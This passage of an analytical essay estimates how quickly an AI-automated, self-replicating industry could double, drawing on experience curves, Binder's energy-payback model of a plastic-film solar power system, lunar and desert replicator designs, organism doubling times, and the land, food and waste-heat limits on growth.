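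Even that sevenfold improvement would shorten each doubling to about four-fifths the length of the one before. All 8.4 doublings would then take about four years instead of more than eight.

### Whether experience is what lowers costs

These results assume that making more of something lowers its cost. Costs might also fall because science advances over time. In an example from the economist Matt Clancy, the cost of solar panels falls 20 percent every two years however many panels companies make, and each 20 percent cut in price doubles demand. Production then doubles every two years, and the figures look exactly like an 80 percent experience curve. If production began to double every month instead, costs would fall by only 0.9 percent per doubling.

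Ordinary data can rarely show which of the two explanations is right, because in most industries production has grown exponentially while costs have fallen exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts for many technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better than a simple trend over time, and that when one method was far off, the other usually was too.

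The Second World War is a better test because military need, rather than cost, determined how many weapons the United States ordered. Orders also rose and fell quickly, so experience did not grow steadily with time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used monthly labor records for 152 series of ships, aircraft and vehicles, and unit costs for more than 500 military products. It found that experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs. For example, Ford's output of one armored car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of work per car kept falling. The effect of experience also varied widely between products.

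If only half of the usual improvement comes from experience, halving the cost might take six doublings instead of three. Starting from world energy use, the final doubling time would then be about four and a half months instead of seven and a half weeks. This could be too pessimistic, since the progress that comes with time comes partly from research in other industries, which AI would also speed up.

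### Parts that do not get cheaper

Some costs have hardly fallen. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) collected about 20,000 data points on solar and wind power in dozens of countries and looked at each part of the cost separately. The costs of solar panels and of installing them, including the other equipment, have both fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year, but installing them costs as much as it did almost three decades ago.

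A likely reason is that turbines became cheaper partly by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size. If these trends continue, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows and costs depend on experience. Wind electricity would still cost $43 and never fall below about $35. A self-replicating industry could have the same problem if, say, robots became ten times cheaper while foundations and cranes did not.

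The cost of raw materials also falls slowly. Wright's 80 percent curve was for labor. For raw materials he found a 95 percent curve, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, which means cumulative production must double nearly 14 times to halve the cost. This matters a lot after full automation, when labor is already cheap and most of the remaining cost is materials and equipment. If all of industry improved as slowly as Wright's raw materials, its doubling time would fall only from twelve months to eight.

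AI might also learn faster than people do. One reader of the Forethought note argued that a superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings to halve a cost, because it could get many things right the first time. Modern engineers, for example, can calculate how strong a rope bridge has to be instead of learning from bridges that fell, as ancient builders did. The reply was that AI might learn ten times as much from each robot, but only as a one-time gain. If it takes three doublings to halve a cost, that gain would cut the doubling time by a little more than half.

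### Why no economy can outgrow its power supply

Binder's approach in the fourth part of his series avoids extrapolating costs. He asks how quickly a power system could produce the energy that went into building it, which is its energy payback time. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. (A megajoule, or MJ, is a little over a quarter of a kilowatt-hour.)

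Even if all the electricity went into making more panels, the panels could add only a tenth of their number each day. In general,

λ ≤ 1 / energy payback time

so the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 times the energy payback time, or about seven days in this example. The limit applies to the whole economy because every mine, factory and robot needs energy. An economy could grow faster than its power supply for a while by using energy more efficiently, but not for long.

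Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so even under ideal conditions their number could not double in much less than eight months. Most of their weight helps them survive 25 years outdoors, a lifespan that an industry doubling every few months would not need.

Binder therefore designs every part of a solar power system to last one year and makes it as light as possible. Reducing weight matters most because the thickness of the layers varies much more than the energy needed to make a kilogram of material. Engineers have far less room to reduce the energy per kilogram because the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, a ratio that has hardly changed in decades.

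Fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in theory generate the energy used to build them about as quickly. Binder prefers solar because fossil fuels would run out and damage the climate, and nuclear plants take a long time to build.

### A solar farm made of plastic film

The panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll over the ground like the sheeting farmers use on fields, and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Instead of silicon, it uses two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. Each layer is half a micrometer thick. Plastic sheets above and below protect them, and thin films of aluminum oxide keep out moisture.

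Binder expects a square meter of the film to supply an average of 40 watts over day and night in a sunny place. Making it takes about 4.1 MJ, which the film would generate in 28 hours. Recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system would take longer.

- **Cables** of insulated copper carry the current 30 to 50 meters to the middle of each one-hectare field. They take about an eighth as much energy to make as the panels.
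- **Converters** raise the voltage so that thinner wires can carry the power over long distances. They take about a third as much energy as the panels. Binder uses ordinary silicon switches, because the silicon carbide in the best modern converters grows too slowly as a crystal.
- **Transmission lines** are bare aluminum wires on steel towers, running at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.
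- **Batteries** store electricity by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. These iron-air batteries return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 percent for lithium-ion batteries. But they take roughly a tenth as much material per unit of energy stored, and most of that material is iron ore, which costs almost no energy to obtain.

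The table shows how many days of the system's output it takes to pay for each part.

| Part | Power used on site | Power sent 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 days | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.8 days | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 1.9 days | 2.0 days |
| Total | 4.3 days | 10.4 days |

Sending the power 3,000 km would raise the total to 28 days. At these longer distances, the transmission line takes more energy to build than everything else combined, so an industry built to double quickly would have its factories next to its solar fields.

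Batteries take energy to make, but they can save more than that by reducing the wire needed for transmission. Without them, a line has to carry the full midday output and sits idle all night, so it needs about two and a half times as much wire for the same average power. Over 1,000 km, the system without batteries takes 12.3 days to generate the energy used to build it, two days longer than the system with them.

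### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy that goes into the system itself, but not the energy needed to build smelters, factories and trucks. Faster growth raises this overhead, as it did for the robot factories in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. If capital grows at the rate λ, its average age is only 1/λ, so when growth is fast, the energy used to build each smelter has been spread over little output.

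Aluminum is the largest example. Binder's smelting cell, also built to last one year, takes about 2,600 gigajoules to make, and the aluminum it produces in a year takes about 62,000. After 16 days, making the aluminum has taken as much energy as making the cell. If the economy grew so fast that the average cell was 16 days old, including the energy used to make the cells would double the energy needed per ton of aluminum.

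Adding up 36 such processes for the 1,000 km system with batteries gives a payback time, in days, of

payback time = 10.4 + 154λ

where λ is now the growth rate per day. The second term is the energy for the factories, which rises as growth speeds up. At the fastest possible rate, λ times the payback time equals 1, so

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The positive solution is λ = 0.0536 per day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/λ, or about 13 days. The payback time at that rate is 18.7 days, and the factories account for a little over eight of those days.

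Binder then adds the time it takes to process materials and build the plants. Most steps take hours, but a new solar field can't produce power before sunrise, and refining copper takes about a week. Most factories take two to three weeks to build. Aluminum cells take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. With these delays, the doubling time is 16 days.

| Design | Energy payback, without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with lags |
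|---|---|---|---|
| On site, daylight only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km, daylight only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |

The daylight-only systems shorten the doubling time less than expected from their short payback times. Factories that stop at dusk produce less, so the industry needs more of them.

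### Delays between factories

The lags in the table assume that every plant is next door to the one it supplies, but materials would also wait in warehouses, on trains and in queues. Each part goes through two or three transfers between the mine and the solar field, so a five-day delay at each would hold up its energy for 10 to 15 days. Binder finds that all four designs would still double in about ten days to a month, even with delays of up to 12 days per transfer. He expects AI to cut most of these delays to less than a day.

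Current delays are much longer. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, large power transformers take two to four years to arrive, and new high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more. Much of that time goes to permits, environmental reviews and lawsuits.

Delays that long would cancel most of the benefit of a better panel. If a system paid back its energy in 10.4 days but every part had to wait two years before producing power, the one-sector lag formula would give a λ of about 1.56 a year and a doubling time of more than five months, ignoring the factories. To double in weeks, builders would therefore need new materials and land that was ready before they started. They would also need permission by then, or would have to build without it.

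### Materials for covering the land

Thin panels use little material, but a power system that covered all land would still need large amounts of some elements. The table gives Binder's figures in millions of tonnes. Reserves are what miners could profitably extract today, and resources also include known deposits that are not yet worth mining.

| Element | For 100 TW | For 1 PW | For 6 PW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
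|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | unknown |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | unknown |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Reserves of cesium and iodine would run out first, at 60 to 70 TW, which is less than two doublings from the world's present energy use. The perovskite layers contain both. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design the layers without cesium.

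Copper shortages are harder to rule out. Binder writes that copper would become scarce only once panels covered most of the land, but his figures imply that this would happen earlier. Known resources of 1,500 million tonnes would be enough for about 1.7 PW of panels, which would cover a little over a quarter of all land, and industry needs copper for many other things. Aluminum could replace much of it. Shortages would therefore force several redesigns, but they probably wouldn't stop the first six doublings.

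A one-year panel lifetime would not be a serious burden. At 16 days per doubling, panels would cover all land before the first ones wore out. Replacing the whole system every year after that would take about 3 percent of its output, and the old panels would supply copper and tin.

### What nobody has shown yet

Nobody has made panels like these on a large scale. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder assumes 25 percent for panels that spend a year outdoors. The panels account for only 1.8 days of the 10.4-day payback time, so even if they took three times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise only to 14 days.

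The batteries have a similar weakness, because they depend on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon. Researchers have tested it for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. With simpler catalysts, the batteries would return 50 percent of the energy put into them instead of 55 percent, which the system could easily tolerate.

The estimates of how much capital and energy the system needs are harder to judge. Binder developed the system with the AI model Claude, which also estimated the size of each factory and how long it would take to build. Relative to what they process, most of the factories weigh between one-sixth as much and the same as those in American statistics, which seems reasonable for plants that only have to last a year. When Binder used the amounts of capital in today's factories instead, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32. If every part of the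 system used twice as much energy as he estimates, the equation would give 21 days, so errors of this size would still leave the doubling time well under a year.

The rest of the economy is a much bigger uncertainty, because the 16-day limit applies only to the power system. In Binder's model of a leaner American economy, making energy free raises λ only from 1.15 to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. Growth would then be limited by steel, machine tools and the other equipment that everything else depends on. Doubling in weeks would require redesigning most of those as well.

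Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, and whose minimum costs are hard to work out from physics. Trucking, for example, now takes about two years to use as much energy as went into building its trucks and other equipment. Binder's design assumes 38 days, mainly because its vehicles would run around the clock. For chip factories he assumes 151 days, compared with 235 today, but this estimate covers only the simple switches in the converters. He makes no such estimate for the advanced chips that would run the robots.

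## Checking the estimates against machine designs and living organisms

The doubling times so far come from industrial statistics and the physics of power systems. We can check them against engineers' designs for self-copying machines and against living things, which already copy themselves. But a copying time means little unless we know what the replicator is given to start with. NASA's summer-study team gave the example of a robot that completes another robot just by inserting a fuse. Such a robot could "reproduce" in seconds, as long as somebody kept delivering robots missing only a fuse.

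### A factory on the Moon

The team's own factory would start with lunar soil and sunlight. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and take a year to unpack. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor 120 meters across out of basalt slabs. Mining robots resembling front loaders would dig a circular pit around the floor and bring soil to its edge.

Each half of the factory has three sections. The first separates the soil into minerals and extracts the useful elements with acid. The second casts and cuts parts from metal and basalt, and makes electronics. The third assembles the parts into machines. A central computer directs the work, and a roof of solar cells supplies the power.

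The team started by assuming that this factory would have a mass of 100 tonnes and copy itself in one year. It chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much to the Moon. It then estimated that a factory would need 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment to make 100 tonnes of its own parts in a working year, so the two assumptions were at least consistent with each other.

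The power estimate is much less certain, ranging from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because the team did not know how much energy the chemical section would use. The seed's 22-tonne solar roof corresponds to a middle value of 1.7 megawatts. If the factory needed 11.5 megawatts and the roof grew in proportion, the roof alone would weigh about 150 tonnes and the whole factory about 227. At 100 tonnes of output a year, the factory would take 2.3 working years to copy itself instead of one.

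The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The text says the factories could match the output of all human industry in 18 years, but by the table that would take 36 calendar years.

Even that figure assumes that the factories cooperate. If each factory builds its own copy alone, their number doubles every working year. If ten factories work on one copy together, they finish it in a tenth of a working year, and the new factory can start helping right away. Their number then grows 2.72-fold per working year, so it doubles every 0.69 working years, or about 1.4 calendar years. The same reasoning shortened the two-year payback time of American factories to a doubling time of 1.4 years.

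So the lunar factory would double every 1.4 to 2 years, close to Binder's results for an economy running on today's clean power. The agreement is weak evidence, since the team picked the copying time first. But the team's list of machines and their weights does show that a year is not an absurd target for a factory that starts with soil.

### The last few percent of the parts

The team also proposed a procedure for reaching full closure. Designers list every part of the factory, add a machine for each part the factory cannot make, and then do the same for the parts of the new machines. The list stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Nobody on the team knew how small a complete machine economy could be.

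Microchips are the hardest components for a self-replicating system to make. Freitas and Merkle note that the lunar design was meant to make all its own materials and parts, including chips, with a chip plant of only 7 tonnes. Ellery writes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that a modern chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. Ellery considers it totally infeasible to include one in a self-replicating system.

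Ellery is right about a 100-tonne seed, but an industry as large as a big country's already contains chip plants, which are a small part of its capital. Closure is easier for larger systems, which is one reason to trust Binder's calculation for a whole economy more than any design for a compact factory.

If the lunar factories imported the last 4 percent of their parts, the first copy would need 4 tonnes from Earth, but the tenth doubling would add 512 factories and require more than 2,000 tonnes.

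*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes a way around this problem. A lunar industry would begin with imported machines that cannot copy themselves. These would use poor local materials to make cruder machines, roughly at the level of 1700s technology, and each generation would then build a more advanced one. Earth would supply the electronics at first, then only the chips, and by the fifth generation the chips would also be made on the Moon.

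In their model, as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, would be enough to produce a self-sustaining industry of 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes could produce up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If that also took about 20 years, the mass of equipment would double roughly ten times, or once every two years. An industry on Earth could skip most of this build-up because it would begin with every kind of machine already in place.

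Ellery looks for parts that a simple factory could make from lunar material. The electric motor matters most, since lathes, drills, pumps and 3D printers are largely motors in different arrangements. Ellery's group first built a motor driven by wires that contract when heated, but its printed plastic parts rubbed too much. A metal version worked but turned only about once per second, because the wires had to cool between contractions. The group then switched to an ordinary electric motor with a core of thin steel layers, and was still working out how to print it.

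For electronics, Ellery considers vacuum tubes, which are far easier to make than chips. They could probably control a lathe but could not run the AI that full automation depends on, so this kind of factory would still need chips or instructions from elsewhere.

### Solar robots in the desert

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a self-replicating system for deserts on Earth. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes small robots running on ceramic tracks among solar panels that would stretch for hundreds of miles across New Mexico. Some robots would scrape up an inch of soil, and others would carry it to electric ovens that separate out iron, aluminum and silicon. Others would turn these materials into panels, tracks and more robots.

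Freitas and Merkle report that the robots would be 10 to 30 centimeters long, with about one for every 10 square meters, and that their number would double every three to six months. The system could grow this fast partly because it would use only the ten most common elements in desert soil, so it would not have to dig up and heat many tonnes of soil to get one tonne of useful material.

Freitas and Merkle also point out that Lackner and Wendt list the elements in the soil but not those in the robots, ovens, sensors or chip plant, and so do not show that the system could make all its own parts. They add that the ovens would run at up to 2,300°C, and that hot hydrogen could leak out and explode in air.

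The solar panels are another reason to doubt the proposed speed. For the system to double in three to six months, its panels would have to generate the energy used to make them within about four to nine months. Today's silicon panels take about a year, not counting the energy needed to make the robots and ovens. The proposed speed therefore requires much lighter panels, as Binder's does.

### What people have built

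As of late 2026, no known machine or factory has made a complete copy of itself from raw materials without human labor. The designs for the Moon and the desert have not been built. People have built simpler self-copying devices since the 1950s, but these assemble their copies from complicated finished parts and do nothing useful.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print the plastic parts for a copy of itself. A person has to buy the metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors, and assemble the copy.

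Factories come closer to self-replication, but with help from people. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* describes a former employer that had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to do the work between runs. Humanoid robot makers also still rely on human workers.

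### A machine shop at one-fifth scale

In his essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposes a metal box one meter on each side, full of small machine tools and robot arms. The box would weigh about 50 kilograms and copy itself in five weeks.

Feynman starts with an ordinary machine shop. The price of the machines minus the cost of their steel is roughly the cost of the labor, about one year of a machinist's work. A professional machinist gave Feynman a similar figure. Feynman then adjusts this estimate in three ways.

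- The tools are one-fifth the usual size, which makes them five times as fast.
- The robot never sleeps or rests, which makes it four times as fast as a person.
- The robot is clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The result is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year.

The first adjustment suggests a general reason for small replicators to be faster. Suppose a cutting tool moves at the same speed whatever its size. At one-fifth scale, it has only a fifth as far to go. The small shop removes a twenty-fifth as much metal per minute as a full-sized one, but its copy contains only a 125th as much metal, so it finishes in a fifth of the time. In general, a process scaled down N times runs about N times faster.

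Small machines make small goods, but they can also build slightly larger machines, which can build still larger ones. Feynman calculates that the quickest approach would be for the machines to multiply at the smallest size and scale up only at the end.

Some equipment does not shrink well. Small ovens lose heat too quickly, and electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the rest of a small machine. Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs to melt at least a cubic meter at a time, enough for about 100 boxes. A single mill could supply about 15,000 boxes, but it would be a full-sized plant, and mills would have to multiply as fast as the boxes.

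### Comparing the two machine designs by energy

A simple formula helps to compare the box with the lunar factory:

copying time = energy used to make each kilogram ÷ power used by each kilogram of machine

The lunar factory uses 17 watts per kilogram, which adds up to about 540 megajoules per kilogram of the copy over one working year. Feynman's box uses 3 kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram, which adds up to about 180 megajoules per kilogram over five weeks. The box copies itself about ten times as fast because it uses three and a half times the power per kilogram and needs a third of the energy.

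The box needs less energy partly because it starts with steel castings, while the lunar factory has to extract its own metal. But according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making a kilogram of steel takes only about 13 megajoules and a kilogram of aluminum about 76, so a better-designed lunar factory could probably copy itself in much less than a year.

The bigger omission is the power supply. At an average of 40 watts per square meter, the box would need 75 square meters of solar panels. Ordinary glass panels covering that area would weigh about 750 kilograms, or 15 times as much as the box, so the power supply would take longer to double than the machine shop's five weeks. With Binder's plastic film, the panels would weigh less than 8 kilograms, which would mostly solve the problem. Feynman suggests wind power instead but has not worked out what building the windmills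 would take.

Feynman also imagines the boxes multiplying on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, from one to a thousand in a year and to a billion two years later. A billion boxes would use 3 TW, about three-quarters of the electricity the world now generates. Each box would also need about a kilogram of parts that it could not make, such as electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. The last doubling alone would use half a million tonnes of these parts in five weeks.

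One commenter argued that replacing plastics and modern alloys with plain steel would make production less efficient, since manufacturers chose those materials for good reasons. Another asked whether each copy would be slightly less precise than the one before. Feynman convincingly answered the second objection by pointing out that between 1750 and 1840, toolmakers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones. The first objection is harder to answer, because every simplification that helps closure may also slow production.

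Five weeks is therefore a plausible time for robots to reproduce a set of small machine tools when others supply the steel, power and electronics, but it is not an estimate for a complete industry.

### How fast organisms double

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains, which can act on what they sense, to estimate how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. They set aside bacteria, which can double in hours but may be too simple to build complicated machines. A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and the eggs become adults in about a week. If no flies died, two could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Davidson and Hadshar's more cautious example is rats, whose population can double in about six weeks.

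The table compares these organisms with the machine designs. It also includes algae, which Binder discusses, and duckweed, a tiny floating plant.

| Replicator | Doubling time in good conditions | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 1.4 to 2 years | Soil and sunlight |
| Desert robots | 3 to 6 months | Soil, air and sunlight |
| Rats | 6 weeks | Food |
| Small machine shop | 5 weeks | Steel, electricity and electronics |
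| Duckweed | 1 to 5 days | Air, light and water with dissolved nutrients |
| Fruit flies | About 1 day | Food |
| Fastest algae | About 2 hours | Air, light and water with dissolved nutrients |

Small organisms reproduce faster partly because they have more surface for their size. A cube one centimeter wide has 6 square centimeters of surface for each cubic centimeter of volume. Cutting it into cubes one millimeter wide raises that to 60. A cell takes in food and gets rid of heat through its surface, so a small cell can do both faster for its weight. Molecules also travel shorter distances inside a small cell, just as the tool does in a small machine shop.

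Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable lower limit on the doubling time of robots. But flies and rats are poor evidence for this, because they eat food that other organisms have already made. They are more like a factory that buys finished parts than one that starts with ore. A rat population can double in six weeks only while there is enough grain. If all the world's grain were already going to rats, their number could grow no faster than the harvest.

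Algae and duckweed are a better comparison because they make their own food. They show that a system can build itself from simple materials in hours or days. However, they take carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, while industry has to crush and melt rock. Machines that used living things as raw material could avoid much of that work, and Freitas has calculated how quickly they could consume the biosphere.

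Even algae sustain their fastest growth only while they are spread thinly. Suppose a pond gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, algae turn 3 percent of it into new tissue, and a kilogram of dry tissue contains 20 megajoules. Each square meter can then produce about 26 grams of dry algae a day. At that rate, 10 grams on a square meter can double in about nine hours, but 200 grams need nearly eight days, however quickly a single cell could divide.

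The same limit would apply to tiny machines. Making them smaller does not bring more sunlight to a square meter of ground, and stacked machines would shade one another and trap heat. How fast they doubled would depend more on how much material they needed for each square meter of sunlight than on the size of each machine.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder objects instead that algae cannot generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or hold up large structures, so nothing like them could power an economy. Davidson and Hadshar recognize part of the problem when they write that replicators useful to people would have to make all the machines in a modern economy, and that no one can write a program that a fruit fly could run.

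Even if this objection is right, small replicators could double quickly, but a fast-growing population of them might not be an industry. An economy that needed power lines, steel mills and chip plants could still lack them long after its smallest machines had doubled many times.

### What nanotechnology would have to do

Nanotechnology here means machines about the size of molecules or cells that could build a wide range of objects very precisely. Davidson and Hadshar treat it as the last stage of industrial growth, after robot factories. They add that AI might develop it sooner, without first building a much larger industry. Growth could then become very fast while most of the old economy was still in place.

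Such machines, though small, would still face physical limits on storing and transmitting power. Binder points out that the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can store. Making the battery's materials means breaking and forming bonds of similar strength, so a battery usually takes much more energy to make than it can hold. Binder's iron-air batteries already avoid much of this energy use, and nanotechnology would not obviously do better. Its wires would also be subject to the same laws of electrical resistance.

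Binder therefore expects the power system of a nanotechnological economy to double in weeks, like his plastic-film design, if the economy stores power overnight and sends it across a country. The system could double faster only if power were used where it was produced. The doubling time would then depend mainly on the thickness of the solar panels, and Binder cannot rule out several days. That figure covers only energy, not chips, vehicles or large buildings.

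A system that did everything locally would also have to spread. NASA's report includes a geometric argument that factories packed together on a flat surface soon surround one another. Only those at the edge have room to add more, so the total area grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. The NASA team replied that the inner factories could keep contributing by sending materials and machines outward, but that requires transport.

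The distances matter a lot only when the machines double extremely fast. Suppose that machines cover one square meter and double their area every day. After 40 days, they would cover about 1.1 million square kilometers. If this were a single circular patch, its edge would be advancing by about 200 kilometers a day. The machines could not spread that fast by building copies only beside themselves, although aircraft could carry them that far, and the wind might too if they were light enough. With a one-year doubling time, the edge of a patch the same size would advance by less than 600 meters a day.

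Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose system of this kind. Hall, a supporter of the idea, noted in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999) "a really remarkable lack of even one detailed design" for a self-copying machine built from physical parts. Metzger and colleagues left nanotechnology out of their 2013 lunar plan because the technology they needed did not exist. In 2026, Binder left atomically precise manufacturing out of his main design because he considered it too speculative.

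Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, which makes it hard to dismiss a doubling time of days altogether. But cells work in water, build mostly with carbon, and don't make industrial products such as steel beams or power lines. An engineering design supports a doubling time of weeks, at least for the power system, while the only support for a whole industry doubling in days comes from living organisms.

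## How large industry can grow before people cannot live beside it

To turn a doubling time into a date, we need to know how many doublings are left before people can no longer live beside the industry. An expanding industry could take the land that grows people's food, or it could make the air too hot to survive in. Both limits can be expressed as an amount of power. The world now uses 18 to 20 TW, and this section counts doublings from 18 TW. Starting from 20 TW would lower each count by 0.15.

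### Land and food

Binder's figure of 6 PW for solar panels on all land, or 40 watts per square meter, is 8.4 doublings from today. It is based on the sunlight at a good desert site, even for Antarctica and Norway, and leaves out the energy that batteries lose overnight. If the true yield were a third lower, industry would reach every land limit about 0.6 doublings sooner.

People would go hungry well before solar panels covered all farmland. According to UN statistics, cropland covers about 16 million of Earth's 149 million square kilometers of land, and pasture covers about 32 million. Most of this farmland feeds animals. Crops that people eat directly grow on roughly 8 million square kilometers and supply about four-fifths of the world's calories. At today's yields, about 10 million square kilometers could therefore feed everyone on plants alone. With less than that, some people would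 starve even if everyone shared the food equally.

How soon cropland shrinks to 10 million square kilometers depends mostly on which land the panels cover first.

| Order in which panels cover land | Area covered when food runs short | Solar power by then | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland first | 6 million km² (4 percent of land) | 240 TW | 3.7 |
| All ice-free land at the same pace | 50 million km² (34 percent) | 2 PW | 6.8 |
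| Everything else first | 124 million km² (83 percent) | 5 PW | 8.1 |

The last row is too optimistic because it leaves the farms with no forests or grasslands around them. Crops depend on rain that forests help recycle and on insects that live outside the fields, so harvests would probably fail earlier.

Market prices would favor solar panels over farms. At 40 watts per square meter, a hectare of panels produces 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth $35,000 even at one cent per kilowatt-hour. A hectare of wheat brings in less than $1,000. Desert land is cheaper than farmland, which favors building there first. But a fast-growing industry would have reason to put its solar fields next to its factories, to avoid building long transmission lines, and many factories stand near farmland.

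*Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024), which considers a hypothetical Sahara covered in solar panels, cautions that no large area of the Earth is uninhabited and that desert ecosystems are extremely fragile.

### From waste heat to warming

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometers, so one watt per square meter over the whole planet is 510 TW. Today's energy use is just under 0.04 watts per square meter.

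The planet absorbs about 239 watts of sunlight per square meter and sends the same amount back to space as infrared radiation. If industry adds heat, the surface has to warm until the outgoing radiation matches the new total. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured in kelvin from absolute zero. The average surface temperature is about 288 K, so the heat needed to raise it to a new temperature T is

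added heat = 239 × ((T / 288)^4 − 1)

Warming the surface by one degree takes 3.3 watts per square meter by this formula, so each added watt warms it by 0.3°C.

The real response would be larger, because a warmer planet has more water vapor to trap heat and less ice to reflect sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by 3°C, or about 0.8°C for each watt per square meter. Using either end of the likely range, 2.5 to 4°C, would move each limit by only about a third of a doubling.

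These are final temperatures. The oceans take decades or longer to warm, so a fast-growing industry could reach a dangerous level of power use well before people felt the resulting heat.

### Deadly heat

People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat can evaporate. The wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface at a given air temperature and humidity. The climate scientists Sherwood and Huber proposed that six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person at rest. They calculated that such heat would occur every year somewhere on Earth after 5 to 7°C of global warming. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that, in later models, such heat could occur in the Persian Gulf and South Asia after 3 to 4°C, though not every year. *Humid heat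 waves at different warming levels* reports that it would return regularly in many densely populated regions at about 4°C.

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so waste heat would need to add only 2.6°C more to reach 4°C. That takes 3.3 watts per square meter, or 1.7 PW, which is 6.5 doublings from today.

A wet-bulb temperature of 35°C is probably too high a limit for human survival. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts the survivable maximum at 26 to 34°C for young adults and 22 to 34°C for older ones, with the lowest values in hot, dry air. In climate chamber tests, body temperature started to rise at around 30 to 31°C under some conditions, according to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C in the 2003 European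 heat wave.

If people could tolerate only 1.3°C of extra warming instead of 2.6°C, industry would reach the limit just one doubling earlier, because added warming doubles each time power doubles.

Most inhabited places would become deadly only with much greater warming. Sherwood and Huber estimated that after 11 to 12°C of warming, wet-bulb temperatures would reach 35°C in the regions where most people now live. Given the warming so far, reaching 12°C would take about 13 more watts per square meter, or 6.8 PW across Earth's surface.

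### Runaway greenhouse and boiling seas

At still higher temperatures, a runaway greenhouse effect could leave the planet unable to cool itself. Very warm, wet air is almost opaque to infrared radiation, so heat escapes only from high in the atmosphere. As the surface warms, more water evaporates, but the upper layers stay at about the same temperature and emit no more radiation. If the planet absorbs more heat than these layers can emit, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 K. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) describes this process.

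*The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a paper on planets heated from inside by tides, reports that published values for the maximum emission range from 280 to 310 watts per square meter. Heat from inside a planet counts toward this maximum just as absorbed sunlight does, and heat from reactors must too. Reaching 310 would take 71 watts per square meter more than the Earth now absorbs.

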